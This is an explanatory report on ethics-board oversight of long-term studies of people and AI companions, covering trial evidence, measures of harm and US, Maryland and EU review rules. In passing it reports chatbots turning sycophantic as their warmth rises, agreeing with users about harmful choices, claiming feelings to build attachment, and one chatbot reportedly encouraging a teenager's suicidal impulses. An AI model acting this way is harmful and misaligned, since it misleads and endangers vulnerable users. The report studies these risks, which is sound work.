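# Ethical oversight of long-term studies of human relationships with AI systems

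## What are long-term studies of people and AI companions, and who watches over them?

An AI companion is any chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers chatbots offered for that purpose, such as those from Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants that people confide in, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford researchers organised with the AI company Anthropic.

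A 2026 survey, reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those think of the chatbot as a friend. This measure is broad and probably includes many people who would never say they had an AI companion.

A long-term study measures the same people repeatedly over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from Google, gives an example of what a single measurement can miss. Someone who raises signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may only be curious, while someone who raises them in ten weekly conversations may be in trouble, even though the amount of text is similar.

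These studies are overseen mostly by ethics boards, which review research on people before and during the work. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in most other countries. How much a board has to worry about depends on what the researchers do to participants, which varies a good deal between kinds of study.

### Four kinds of study

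Some researchers survey people who already use a chatbot, and then survey them again. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. An ethics board approved the study, and participants consented before each survey. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. These surveys don't change the chatbots people use, so ethics boards mostly ask about privacy and what the researchers will do if an answer reveals distress. The weakness of these surveys is that people stop answering, as 63% of the sample did in the Character.AI study. The researchers adjusted their statistics for the loss, but they still can't know whether a particular person stopped out of boredom or because they were doing worse.

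Diary and interview studies collect people's own accounts in more depth, usually from far fewer people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combined 18 interviews with an analysis of Reddit posts. *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (Ventura and Köbis, 2024) recommends experience sampling, a method similar to a diary in which participants report their feelings and behaviour throughout the day. It captures small shifts that people would forget by the time of an interview. It also requires a lot of effort from participants, and reporting daily on their feelings about a chatbot may lead them to think about it more.

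In a trial, researchers assign participants at random to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or another activity, so that any later difference between the groups is likely to come from the assignment. Mitchell and colleagues describe several such trials. In one, Kirk and colleagues exposed people for four weeks to relationship-seeking AI, meaning a chatbot made to show warmth, claim feelings or experiences, and build a bond with the user. Researchers can also take the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most of them used ChatGPT for work and errands, so we can learn little from the trial about what losing a companion would be like.

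Trials raise the most serious ethical concerns because, if the chatbot harms participants, the researchers are the ones who assigned it to them. Trials are also the only one of these designs that can show with any confidence that a chatbot caused an effect.

Company logs are the remaining source of data. A chatbot's operator normally stores the conversations, and researchers with access can study them without recruiting anyone. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released, with consent, ten people's conversations with an AI companion, a total of 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days, taken from the app's own records. Logs show how people behave when no researcher has set them a task, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most logs and that users may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share.

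Researchers can also replace human participants with a language model that plays the user. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a safe way to explore harmful conversations. But simulated users become unrealistic over long periods, and they cannot reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the model's training data, so researchers still have to follow real people to study effects that build up over years.

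### From weeks to years

So far, few researchers have followed people for long. Mitchell and colleagues say controlled trials last "typically weeks", and most of those they describe run from 21 days to four weeks. The longest study they include in that group lasted 12 weeks. In the surveys that last a full year, researchers question people at intervals but don't control the chatbots they use.

Researchers usually call such work "longitudinal", which hides these differences. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviewed 17 longitudinal studies and found that most used the label for themselves but none defined it. Few tracked how behaviour or well-being changed during the study; most compared a measurement at the start with one at the end. This is a problem for oversight as well as for science, because a team that measures people only at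 the start and the end cannot notice partway through that someone is doing badly.

Pi and Hunter ask for clear criteria for what counts as a longitudinal study, more varied participants, and stronger ethical safeguards in studies that may touch on emotionally sensitive topics. They also want researchers to register their protocols in advance. Registration would also help ethics boards because it leaves a public record of what the team promised to measure.

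In November 2025 Purdue University announced a more ambitious project, a three-year study led by the psychologist Louis Tay and funded by a $3.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, a private funder. Brouk reports in *$3.5M grant to aid Purdue Psychological Sciences researcher’s examination of AI* that Tay and two collaborators at the University of Toronto, Ashton Anderson and Karina Vold, will design free chatbots that act as "reflective coaches" and collect longitudinal data on users' well-being, health and relationships. The foundation says the plan includes experiments, longitudinal studies and behavioural measures such as phone use and video, and it expects the team to publish datasets and open-source chatbots. At the end of 2025 the team was still building its chatbot, under the name Florea AI. Individual participants may take part for much less than the full three years.

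The Purdue chatbots are meant to discourage dependence. Tay, Vold and Anderson, in *Psychological Sciences researcher*, imagine a user who wants help apologising for a forgotten birthday. Their chatbot would offer to draft the apology, but would first ask how the person feels about what happened and what they want to express. This is gentler than a chatbot that claims to miss its user, but it is still meant to change people's character by making them more patient and empathetic, and participants ought to know that before agreeing to take part.

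### Ethics boards and the Belmont principles

Before a study starts, the researchers send the board a protocol covering whom they will recruit, what will happen to participants, what could go wrong, what the consent form contains and who will see the data. The board can approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse. An American board has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. Once the study is running, the board relies heavily on the researchers to report problems and ask before changing anything. It seldom meets participants. Some research never goes before a board because the law does not always require it.

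American review boards work from three principles in *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979 after scandals in medical research. According to Harvard Law School's *Belmont Report Plain Language Summary* (2026), researchers must always follow all three. *The Belmont Report* pairs each principle with a practical task.

Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in a study, and that those less able to decide get extra protection. Researchers apply this principle through informed consent, which requires them to explain the study, check that the person understands it, and accept a refusal. Timing makes this difficult with AI companions, because a person can understand on the first day that they might become attached to a chatbot and still have little idea how that would feel in the second year.

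Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as the research allows. The board weighs the benefits against the harms. In a drug trial the benefit and the side effect are often separate, but here they may come from the same design features. Linthicum reports that features that ease loneliness or give someone a safe place to practise conversation can also produce dependency and isolation. A board therefore cannot simply tell the researchers to remove the risky features, because that may remove the benefits too.

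Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, and it applies to how researchers select participants. Lonely people are easy to recruit for a study of AI companions and may have the most to lose from it, while the findings may improve a product that a company sells to everybody. But a study that excludes people at risk will not help to protect them. Pi and Hunter name children, older adults and people with mental health conditions as groups who may face distinct risks that researchers have barely explored.

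### What makes these studies hard to oversee

A study may create the attachment it is meant to measure. In a four-week study for *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions used a plain chatbot that the researchers supplied. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved close to their perceptions of their own companions, even though nobody had made it especially warm. The researchers did not measure grief at parting, so this does not prove that a study can produce a bond somebody would mourn.

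The chatbot can also change during a study. A drug trial uses the same pill throughout, whereas companies update their models whenever they like. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports research in which some users grieved when their companion's personality was updated. After an update, participants are talking to something the board never reviewed, and the update itself may hurt them. Even without an update, a chatbot may adapt to its user. Ventura and Köbis note that when person and chatbot keep adjusting to each other, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a change. They propose that researchers build their own chatbots and adjust them on a randomised schedule, which would also let the team decide when participants face a change.

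Long-term studies also produce detailed personal records, because people tell a companion about their family, their health and their worries. In a study by Behnam and colleagues, one of the ten participants exchanged 12,627 messages with the companion in 115 days, about 110 a day. Before releasing the data, the team rewrote every message and replaced names and other direct identifiers, but kept what the person had said and why. Software then built a profile of each person's stated facts and a "persona" of how they think, feel and decide. When the team tested other AI systems on the same task, the systems inferred more about people than they had revealed. A participant in a long study may therefore have to worry about wrong guesses in their file as well as the true things they disclosed.

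Finally, a single company may own both the chatbot and the data. University researchers then need its permission to see conversations and its cooperation to keep the chatbot stable. Linthicum favours closer partnerships between companies and universities, because companies hold the data and academics bring an independence that industry studies often lack. But that independence is hard to maintain when a finding, such as that a chatbot's warmth harms people, could cost the company money. Tay told Brouk that many makers of AI companions have strong financial reasons to maximise engagement.

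### The example study

An invented study, here called the example study, has all of these difficulties. A university team and a company enrol 2,000 adults for three years. Everyone uses the company's chatbot, which stores what they tell it and uses it in later conversations. Half of them, chosen at random, get a warmer version that expresses more affection, talks as though it had feelings and says it looks forward to the next conversation. The other half get the ordinary version. Every three months, all participants answer questions about loneliness, mood and the time they spend with other people, and the company keeps their conversations with the chatbot.

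At three years, the example study would last thirteen times as long as the 12-week study that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Among the ten people in Behnam and colleagues' data, the middle of the range is roughly ten messages a day, counting both sides of the conversation. At that rate, 2,000 participants would generate about 22 million messages in three years. That is more than anyone could read, so software would have to do most of the screening for signs of harm.

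Many participants would probably stop responding. At the retention rate in *Living with AI Companions*, only about 742 of the 2,000 would still be answering questions after the first year, though payments and reminders should keep more of them. Some of those who stop responding may still talk to the chatbot every night, and the ethics board would have to decide, before anyone enrols, what the team owes them.

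## How much harm can taking part cause?

In the example study, 1,000 people would spend three years with a chatbot that researchers had made more affectionate. An ethics board deciding whether to allow this would want to know how such a chatbot affects people. The closest evidence comes from a British trial with a similar design, although it lasted only four weeks.

### A trial with five levels of warmth

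*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults whose mix of age, gender and race matched the census. Each person talked to one of five versions of the same language model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

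To make the versions, the researchers trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model warm, humorous and ready to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team used the vector at full and half strength in both directions, and left one version unaltered. A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different style, the steered model barely changed, while models given written instructions changed a lot. With a steering vector, a board can be fairly sure that participants will get the level of warmth described in the protocol.

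The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. Comparing the two groups helps show whether repeated contact matters, but this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

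Kirk and colleagues compared people who used either warm version of the chatbot with those who used either cold version. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a warm version felt more understood (by 10.3 points), sadder when each week's conversations ended (6.0), more reliant on the chatbot (2.7) and more comfortable telling it personal things (2.5). They were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

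People became most attached to the half-strength warm version, and the full-strength version put some people off. A board therefore can't assume that a mild increase in warmth is safer than a large one. The researchers also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from the unaltered version to the half-strength warm one. The "ordinary" chatbot in the example study would probably be somewhat relationship-seeking too, so the board would have to consider the risk to all 2,000 participants.

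The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health over the four weeks. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations on either side, which is tiny compared with how much people ordinarily differ from one another. This is good evidence that four weeks of warmth neither helped nor harmed the average participant. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

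People who talked about their feelings finished with slightly lower emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who talked about politics. Compared with the single-session group, those who talked about politics had improved and those who talked about their feelings had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot about feelings may deprive people of the benefit of doing something else, rather than harm them directly.

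The chatbot's memory had little effect on participants' attachment and none on their health, although they clearly noticed it. This is mildly reassuring for the example study, whose chatbot also remembers. But a month of summaries from short chats contains much less information than three years of conversation.

Some possible harms don't appear in health scores. The warm versions moved participants 4.9 points towards believing that AI is really conscious. The steering vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In tests without participants, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than any in the trial, but the trend should worry a board. A very warm chatbot may simply agree with someone who is thinking of cutting off a relative or stopping a medicine, and that can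 do harm whether or not the person is attached to the chatbot.

### What "one in 23" means

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder each week to stop talking to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. The idea comes from addiction research, which distinguishes wanting from liking. The pattern appeared in 23% of participants, and the researchers treat it as a sign that dependency may be forming.

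They expressed the effect of warmth as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must meet a risk for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among people exposed − risk among people not exposed)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The odds reported in the trial imply that roughly 21% of people with a cold chatbot showed it, against 25% of people with a warm one. The effect was larger when warmth and personal conversation came together, as they usually do with an AI companion. In that group, one extra person in every 11 showed the pattern, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot.

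If these figures held for the 1,000 people with the warmer chatbot in the example study, there would be about 43 or 91 extra cases. The actual number could be lower, because the example study compares a warmer chatbot with an ordinary one, and they differ less than a warm and a cold one. It could also be higher, because three years gives the pattern far longer to develop.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what was measured, which was the direction of two sets of ratings over four weeks. A very slight rise or fall was enough to put someone in the group. The ratings of wanting came from a single weekly question about sadness. The figure of 23 is statistically weak, because the researchers tested only for an increase in risk. A test for a change in either direction would have put the result right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger. A board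 could reasonably treat both figures as an early warning, but it can't use them to estimate how many people will become ill or see their lives suffer.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial, and the problem of heavy use

The other large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tested nine conditions, combining three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

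Boards should check which version of the paper a research team cites. The March 2025 version emphasised differences between the conditions. Voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but this advantage faded with heavy use, and personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier. The abstract of the October 2025 version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. A team that cites the March version to argue that voice is safer than text is therefore using a result that the researchers no longer put forward.

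Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more did worse. This does not show that heavier use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the chatbots but let people choose how long to use them. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a breakup, may lead to both. OpenAI says in its summary of the research that it cannot establish causation for these factors.

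Heavy use is still worth monitoring. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined the trial alongside data from ChatGPT itself. In both, signs of emotional dependence and lower socialising were more common among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth. Most people used the chatbot in a fairly neutral or practical way. If a participant in the example study starts spending four hours a night with the chatbot, the team has a reason to check on them, whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them.

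To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to control how much people use AI companions. Zhao and colleagues came closest with their trial, in which giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness, but they didn't study companions. A trial that assigned people to spend hours a day with an AI companion could test the effects directly, but a board would find it much harder to approve.

### Chatbots against other activities

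The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Two smaller trials did make that kind of comparison.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

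They did find that people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The scale measured only how far an answer lay from neutral, so a person who thought the chatbot had greatly helped their marriage scored the same as one who thought it had greatly hurt it. The finding suggests who may be most open to influence, but it gives a board little evidence about whether that influence is bad.

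UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the other trial, which took place at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, first-year students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC Psychology, 296 students took part and only those who texted a person became less lonely. Students who chatted with Sam did no better than those who kept a journal.

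Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, a result similar to the brief lift that Kirk and colleagues saw. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports more favourable earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with people did. Timing may help to explain such results, because a study that measures people soon after a conversation may pick up a benefit that has gone two weeks later.

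These trials suggest that the most likely harm to an average participant is lost time. Participants may lose nothing if the chatbot replaces an hour of television, but an hour they would have spent with a new friend at university is a real loss, and a questionnaire about the chatbot won't reveal it. This is one reason to ask participants in the example study about time with other people.

### Surveys that last longer

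Only surveys have followed people for anything close to a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, but only 979 answered all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

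Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This looks like a vicious circle, and it is the strongest sign so far that harm might build up over months. But the link from increased use to later isolation depended on the measure. It appeared with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, heavier chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

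The order of events in such a survey helps identify causes, since a later change can't cause an earlier one, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A person whose marriage is slowly failing may turn to a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July because of the marriage rather than the chatbot. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but many troubles don't show up as events.

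Research on Character.AI users suggests who may be at greater risk. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, draws on a survey that asked users their main reason for using the chatbots, such as entertainment, information or companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from the chatbots had lower well-being. The headline goes further than the evidence allows, because nobody assigned these people to use Character.AI, and people with few friends and low spirits have good reason to look for support. A board still has grounds to expect that the people most drawn to the example study will include many who are already struggling.

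### Is this really addiction?

The British trial gives little reason to call these effects, such as slightly higher ratings for sadness on a Friday afternoon, an addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that people with a severe addiction keep gambling or using a substance while it damages their health or livelihood, and the trial found no measurable damage. Larger doses also usually deepen an addiction, but the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than the moderately warm one.

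Other researchers use the word "addiction" more freely. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, reports on an analysis of online forums that describes three types of chatbot addiction. Forum posts can show how people describe their distress and what they have tried in order to stop, but not how common the problem is, since people who use a chatbot without trouble have little reason to post. A post also can't replace a clinical assessment.

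Research teams should therefore keep the word "addiction" out of consent forms and press releases. The word matters less in assessing risk, because a participant who cries for a week after researchers take the chatbot away has suffered harm, even if no psychologist would call that person addicted.

### Would the example study be minimal risk?

Under US rules, research is minimal risk if the harm researchers expect is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Ethics boards can often review such research more lightly.

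The company in the example study would have a decent argument for the label. Warm chatbots are already part of daily life, and a third of the people in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Four weeks with a warmer chatbot did no detectable harm to the average person's health. The questionnaires every three months are like those people fill in at a doctor's surgery.

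But only 4% of those people had used AI in this way every day, so a daily AI companion is not part of ordinary life for most adults. Being randomly assigned a warm chatbot in a study also differs from choosing one and being free to switch to another. A four-week trial with healthy adults might well qualify as minimal risk. The three-year example study should not, because the evidence covers too little time, too little use and too few vulnerable people.

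Participants in the trials used the chatbots very little. Those in the British trial had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes over a month, a total of 100 to 200 minutes, which is less than some people spend with an AI companion in an evening. A board also cannot predict the effects of a longer study by simply extending the trend. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At that rate it would rise by about 300 points in three years, on a scale that stops at 100. The increase must slow at some point, but nobody has followed people for long enough to know when.

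Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people with the warmer chatbot got worse by one standard deviation, a marked decline, while the other 950 improved by a twentieth of one. The average would show almost no change. Trials that recruit from the general population are unlikely to detect such a group. If one in 20 participants in the British trial had been severely depressed, each version of the chatbot would have had only about 20 of them, or 100 in all, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

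The most serious harms are rarer still. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes the death of a 14-year-old whose chatbot, according to the magazine, encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses. His mother sued Character.AI, which has since restricted use by under-18s. A board can't estimate how often such things happen from one death, or from a short trial in which nothing went badly wrong. In the British trial, participants used the button for reporting harm only to report technical faults. If this means that none of the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot came to serious harm, the true risk could still have been as high as one in 665 over four weeks, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of people). If the risk stayed at that upper limit for three years, or 39 such periods, about 110 of the 2,000 people in the example study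 would come to serious harm.

The true figure is probably far lower, and it may be close to zero. But the company and the university could not show that from the existing trials, which provide the least evidence about the people at greatest risk. The board could still approve the study as research with more than minimal risk, which would require the team to explain what it will do for participants who differ from the average.

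## Which studies must an ethics board approve, and which need no approval?

In the United States, whether an ethics board would review the example study depends more on who funds it than on how risky it is. The main law is the Common Rule, which the federal government first published in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017. The Common Rule's ethical foundations include the Belmont principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

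Under the rule, a study needs approval only if it counts as research, involves human subjects, has federal backing and isn't exempt. When several institutions take part, each must also determine whether it is "engaged" in the research, because only engaged institutions have duties of their own.

### Is it research on human subjects?

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of its chatbot to see which keeps more subscribers can argue that it only wants to improve its own product. Universities make a similar distinction. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Research Policy Term Definition*, for example, does not count work designed to improve internal practices as research.

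The company's argument that its experiment isn't research is weaker if the company also wants to find out whether affectionate chatbots make people lonelier, and to publish the answer. This is because the definition of research depends on the purpose of the work. Two companies could run the same experiment, with the same risk to users, and only one of them would be doing research.

A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as intervening, so giving people a warmer chatbot for a study does too.

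Stored conversations are harder to classify. Information is identifiable only if the researcher can readily work out whose it is, so a team that receives logs without names may not be studying human subjects. But someone's messages to a companion may mention their employer, their street and their daughter's illness, which together could identify them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators doubt the current definition protects privacy well enough, because AI is making it easier to re-identify people. Federal agencies must re-examine the definition at least every four years, but a board can already decide that a particular set of conversations is identifiable.

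### Who pays for the study?

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It therefore doesn't normally cover tests that a company runs on its own product with its own money, even if the work is clearly research and the company plans to publish it.

A university or other institution that does federally funded research must give the government a written promise to follow the rule, called a Federalwide Assurance. Until March 2026, the form included a box that extended the promise to all of the institution's research, whoever paid for it. If an institution ticked the box, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), could also investigate its privately funded studies.

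OHRP's current form, *FWA Form to 2029*, no longer has a box for extending the federal rule to all of a university's research. In *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, which gives the reasons for the change, OHRP says that universities can still do this as internal policy, but that the office will no longer oversee the privately funded studies. The change may also affect which studies some state laws cover, for example in Virginia, and OHRP delayed it to give institutions time to talk to their legislatures.

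No federal office can now check a university board's work on a privately funded study, even if the board does the same work as before. This matters most when the funder is a company with a product to protect.

University policies still cover a lot of privately funded research. Duke University Health System's *Research Subject to the DUHS HRPP* (2026) includes research that any employee conducts or directs using the system's property or facilities. Michigan State University may consider itself engaged in a study when a foundation or business gives the university money for it. A private foundation funds the three-year Purdue project, so whether the project needs approval would depend on a policy like these unless it also receives federal money.

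### Which institutions are "engaged"?

In the example study, a company and a university would share the work. HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions* dates from 2008 and isn't binding, but it still reflects OHRP's general thinking. An institution is engaged if its staff do any of the following for the research:

- obtain data about participants by intervening or interacting with them
- obtain identifiable private information about them
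- obtain their consent.

A company that only provides a service is not engaged in the research if the service earns no authorship or other professional credit, the company normally provides it for purposes other than research, and its staff don't administer whatever the study is testing. A firm that transcribes interviews would meet these conditions, but the company in the example study would not, because its staff would deliver the warmer chatbot. If HHS funded the study, the company would need its own assurance and a board's approval, though it could sign an agreement to use the university's board.

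Under the same guidance, the university's board may not have to review the study, because designing an experiment does not by itself make an institution engaged in the research. A professor could help plan the warmer chatbot, let the company run the experiment, and then analyse the results after the company had removed all identifying details. The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) describes how critics attacked similar reasoning by Cornell's board about the Facebook emotion experiment. A board should therefore ask who planned the experiment as well as who will handle the data.

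### Exempt research

Surveys and interviews with adults are exempt, even when a federal agency pays for them, if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone. They are also exempt if a leak could not reasonably expose people to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If the answers are identifiable and sensitive, the study can still be exempt after a limited review, in which the board checks how the researchers will protect privacy and confidentiality.

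Many surveys of people with AI companions could be exempt, including ones that last a year. The conditions for exemption deal almost entirely with what could happen if participants' answers were disclosed. In a long-term study, the bigger risk may be that a participant's answers become more hopeless with each survey, and the conditions do not require anyone to check what the researchers would do about it.

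Researchers can use existing public material, such as Reddit posts, without approval. They can also use existing private conversations without approval if they record the information without identifiers and don't contact the people concerned or try to identify them.

Experiments can also be exempt, but only if they are "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. One example in the regulation is playing an online game. An experiment in which people use an affectionate chatbot for three years would be too long to qualify, and even the four-week British trial that Kirk and colleagues ran would have had trouble meeting this standard.

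### Expedited and full review

Research that isn't exempt gets either expedited or full review. In an expedited review, one experienced board member can approve the study without a meeting. Expedited review is available for certain kinds of minimal-risk research, including much survey and interview work, and for minor changes to already approved research.

Full review takes place at a meeting. A majority of the board must attend, including at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study. Members with a conflicting interest may take part only to provide information, so a member who consulted for the chatbot company could not vote on the example study.

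The example study needs a full review because it poses more than minimal risk. This affects how carefully the board examines the plan at the start and how closely it follows the study afterward.

### Why yearly review matters in a long study

Under the old Common Rule, boards had to review every non-exempt study again at least once a year. The revised rule, which took effect in January 2019, keeps this requirement for studies that need full review. Studies that qualify for expedited or limited review no longer need yearly review unless the board decides otherwise.

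Skipping annual review makes sense for most low-risk research, such as a survey about shopping habits, because a board gains little from a yearly form confirming that the study hasn't changed. But in a study of AI companions, the risk can grow even if the paperwork stays the same, because participants may become more attached and the company may update the chatbot. If a board classed the example study as minimal risk and gave it expedited review, no member would have to look at it again for three years.

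The researchers would still have to report problems and ask before changing anything, but these duties only help if the researchers notice the problem and recognise the change. A company that updates its model every few weeks may treat an update as ordinary maintenance, and the university may not hear about it.

A board that keeps regular reviews can review a study more than once a year, observe the research, and require someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. For the example study, the board could ask the company for a record of every update to either version. Yearly review alone would be too slow. If the answers at three months showed that people were getting worse, nine months could pass before the board's next scheduled review.

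Continuing review also normally stops once only data analysis remains, even if the data still identify people. In the example study, researchers could keep analysing the stored conversations for years after the last participant left without the board having to review the work again.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

A company that pays for its own research may still need a board's approval if its chatbot is a medical device. Under US law, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. Congress has excluded software meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot offered for friendship is therefore usually not a device, but it could become one if the company advertised it as a treatment for depression.

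Studies that test a device's safety or effectiveness come under the Food and Drug Administration's rules on consent and ethics review, whoever funds them. Those rules still require review at least once a year, without the Common Rule's newer exceptions. In September 2022 the agency proposed bringing the two sets of rules closer together, but the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the proposal had not been finalised.

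Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about what they promise. Measuring loneliness and mood, as the example study does, would not make the chatbot a device. If the company planned to use the results to sell the chatbot as a treatment, the board should ask whether the agency's rules apply before anyone enrols.

### Maryland's law on private research

Some states go further than the federal government. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* (FindLaw) requires anyone doing research on people to follow the federal rules, even where those rules would not otherwise apply. In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the law was meant to fill the gap left by the federal funding test. Exempt research stays exempt, but the letter quotes federal advice that researchers should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt.

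The law also lets anyone ask to see a board's minutes, with confidential parts removed. The state's Attorney General can go to court to stop unlawful research but, according to Justia's *Maryland Health*, cannot duplicate federal enforcement or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted.

In 2014 two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken this law by experimenting on users. The Attorney General said his office would review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objects that this reading would put companies in many industries at risk of breaking the law whenever they ran a basic product test.

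That worry seems overstated, because Maryland adopted the federal definition of research along with the federal rules. A test meant only to improve one company's product would often fall outside that definition, though a published three-year experiment on loneliness is much harder to describe as product testing. Maryland has a little under 2% of the US population, so if the company recruited nationwide, it could expect about 36 of its 2,000 participants to live there. It is less clear whether a company based in another state would be conducting research in Maryland when those people chatted with its AI at home. A cautious company might avoid the question by not recruiting Maryland residents.

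### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and does not set up a general system of ethics review. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that built a warm chatbot just for a trial could use this exemption, but the company in the example study could not, because it already offers its chatbot to the public. Article 2 also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

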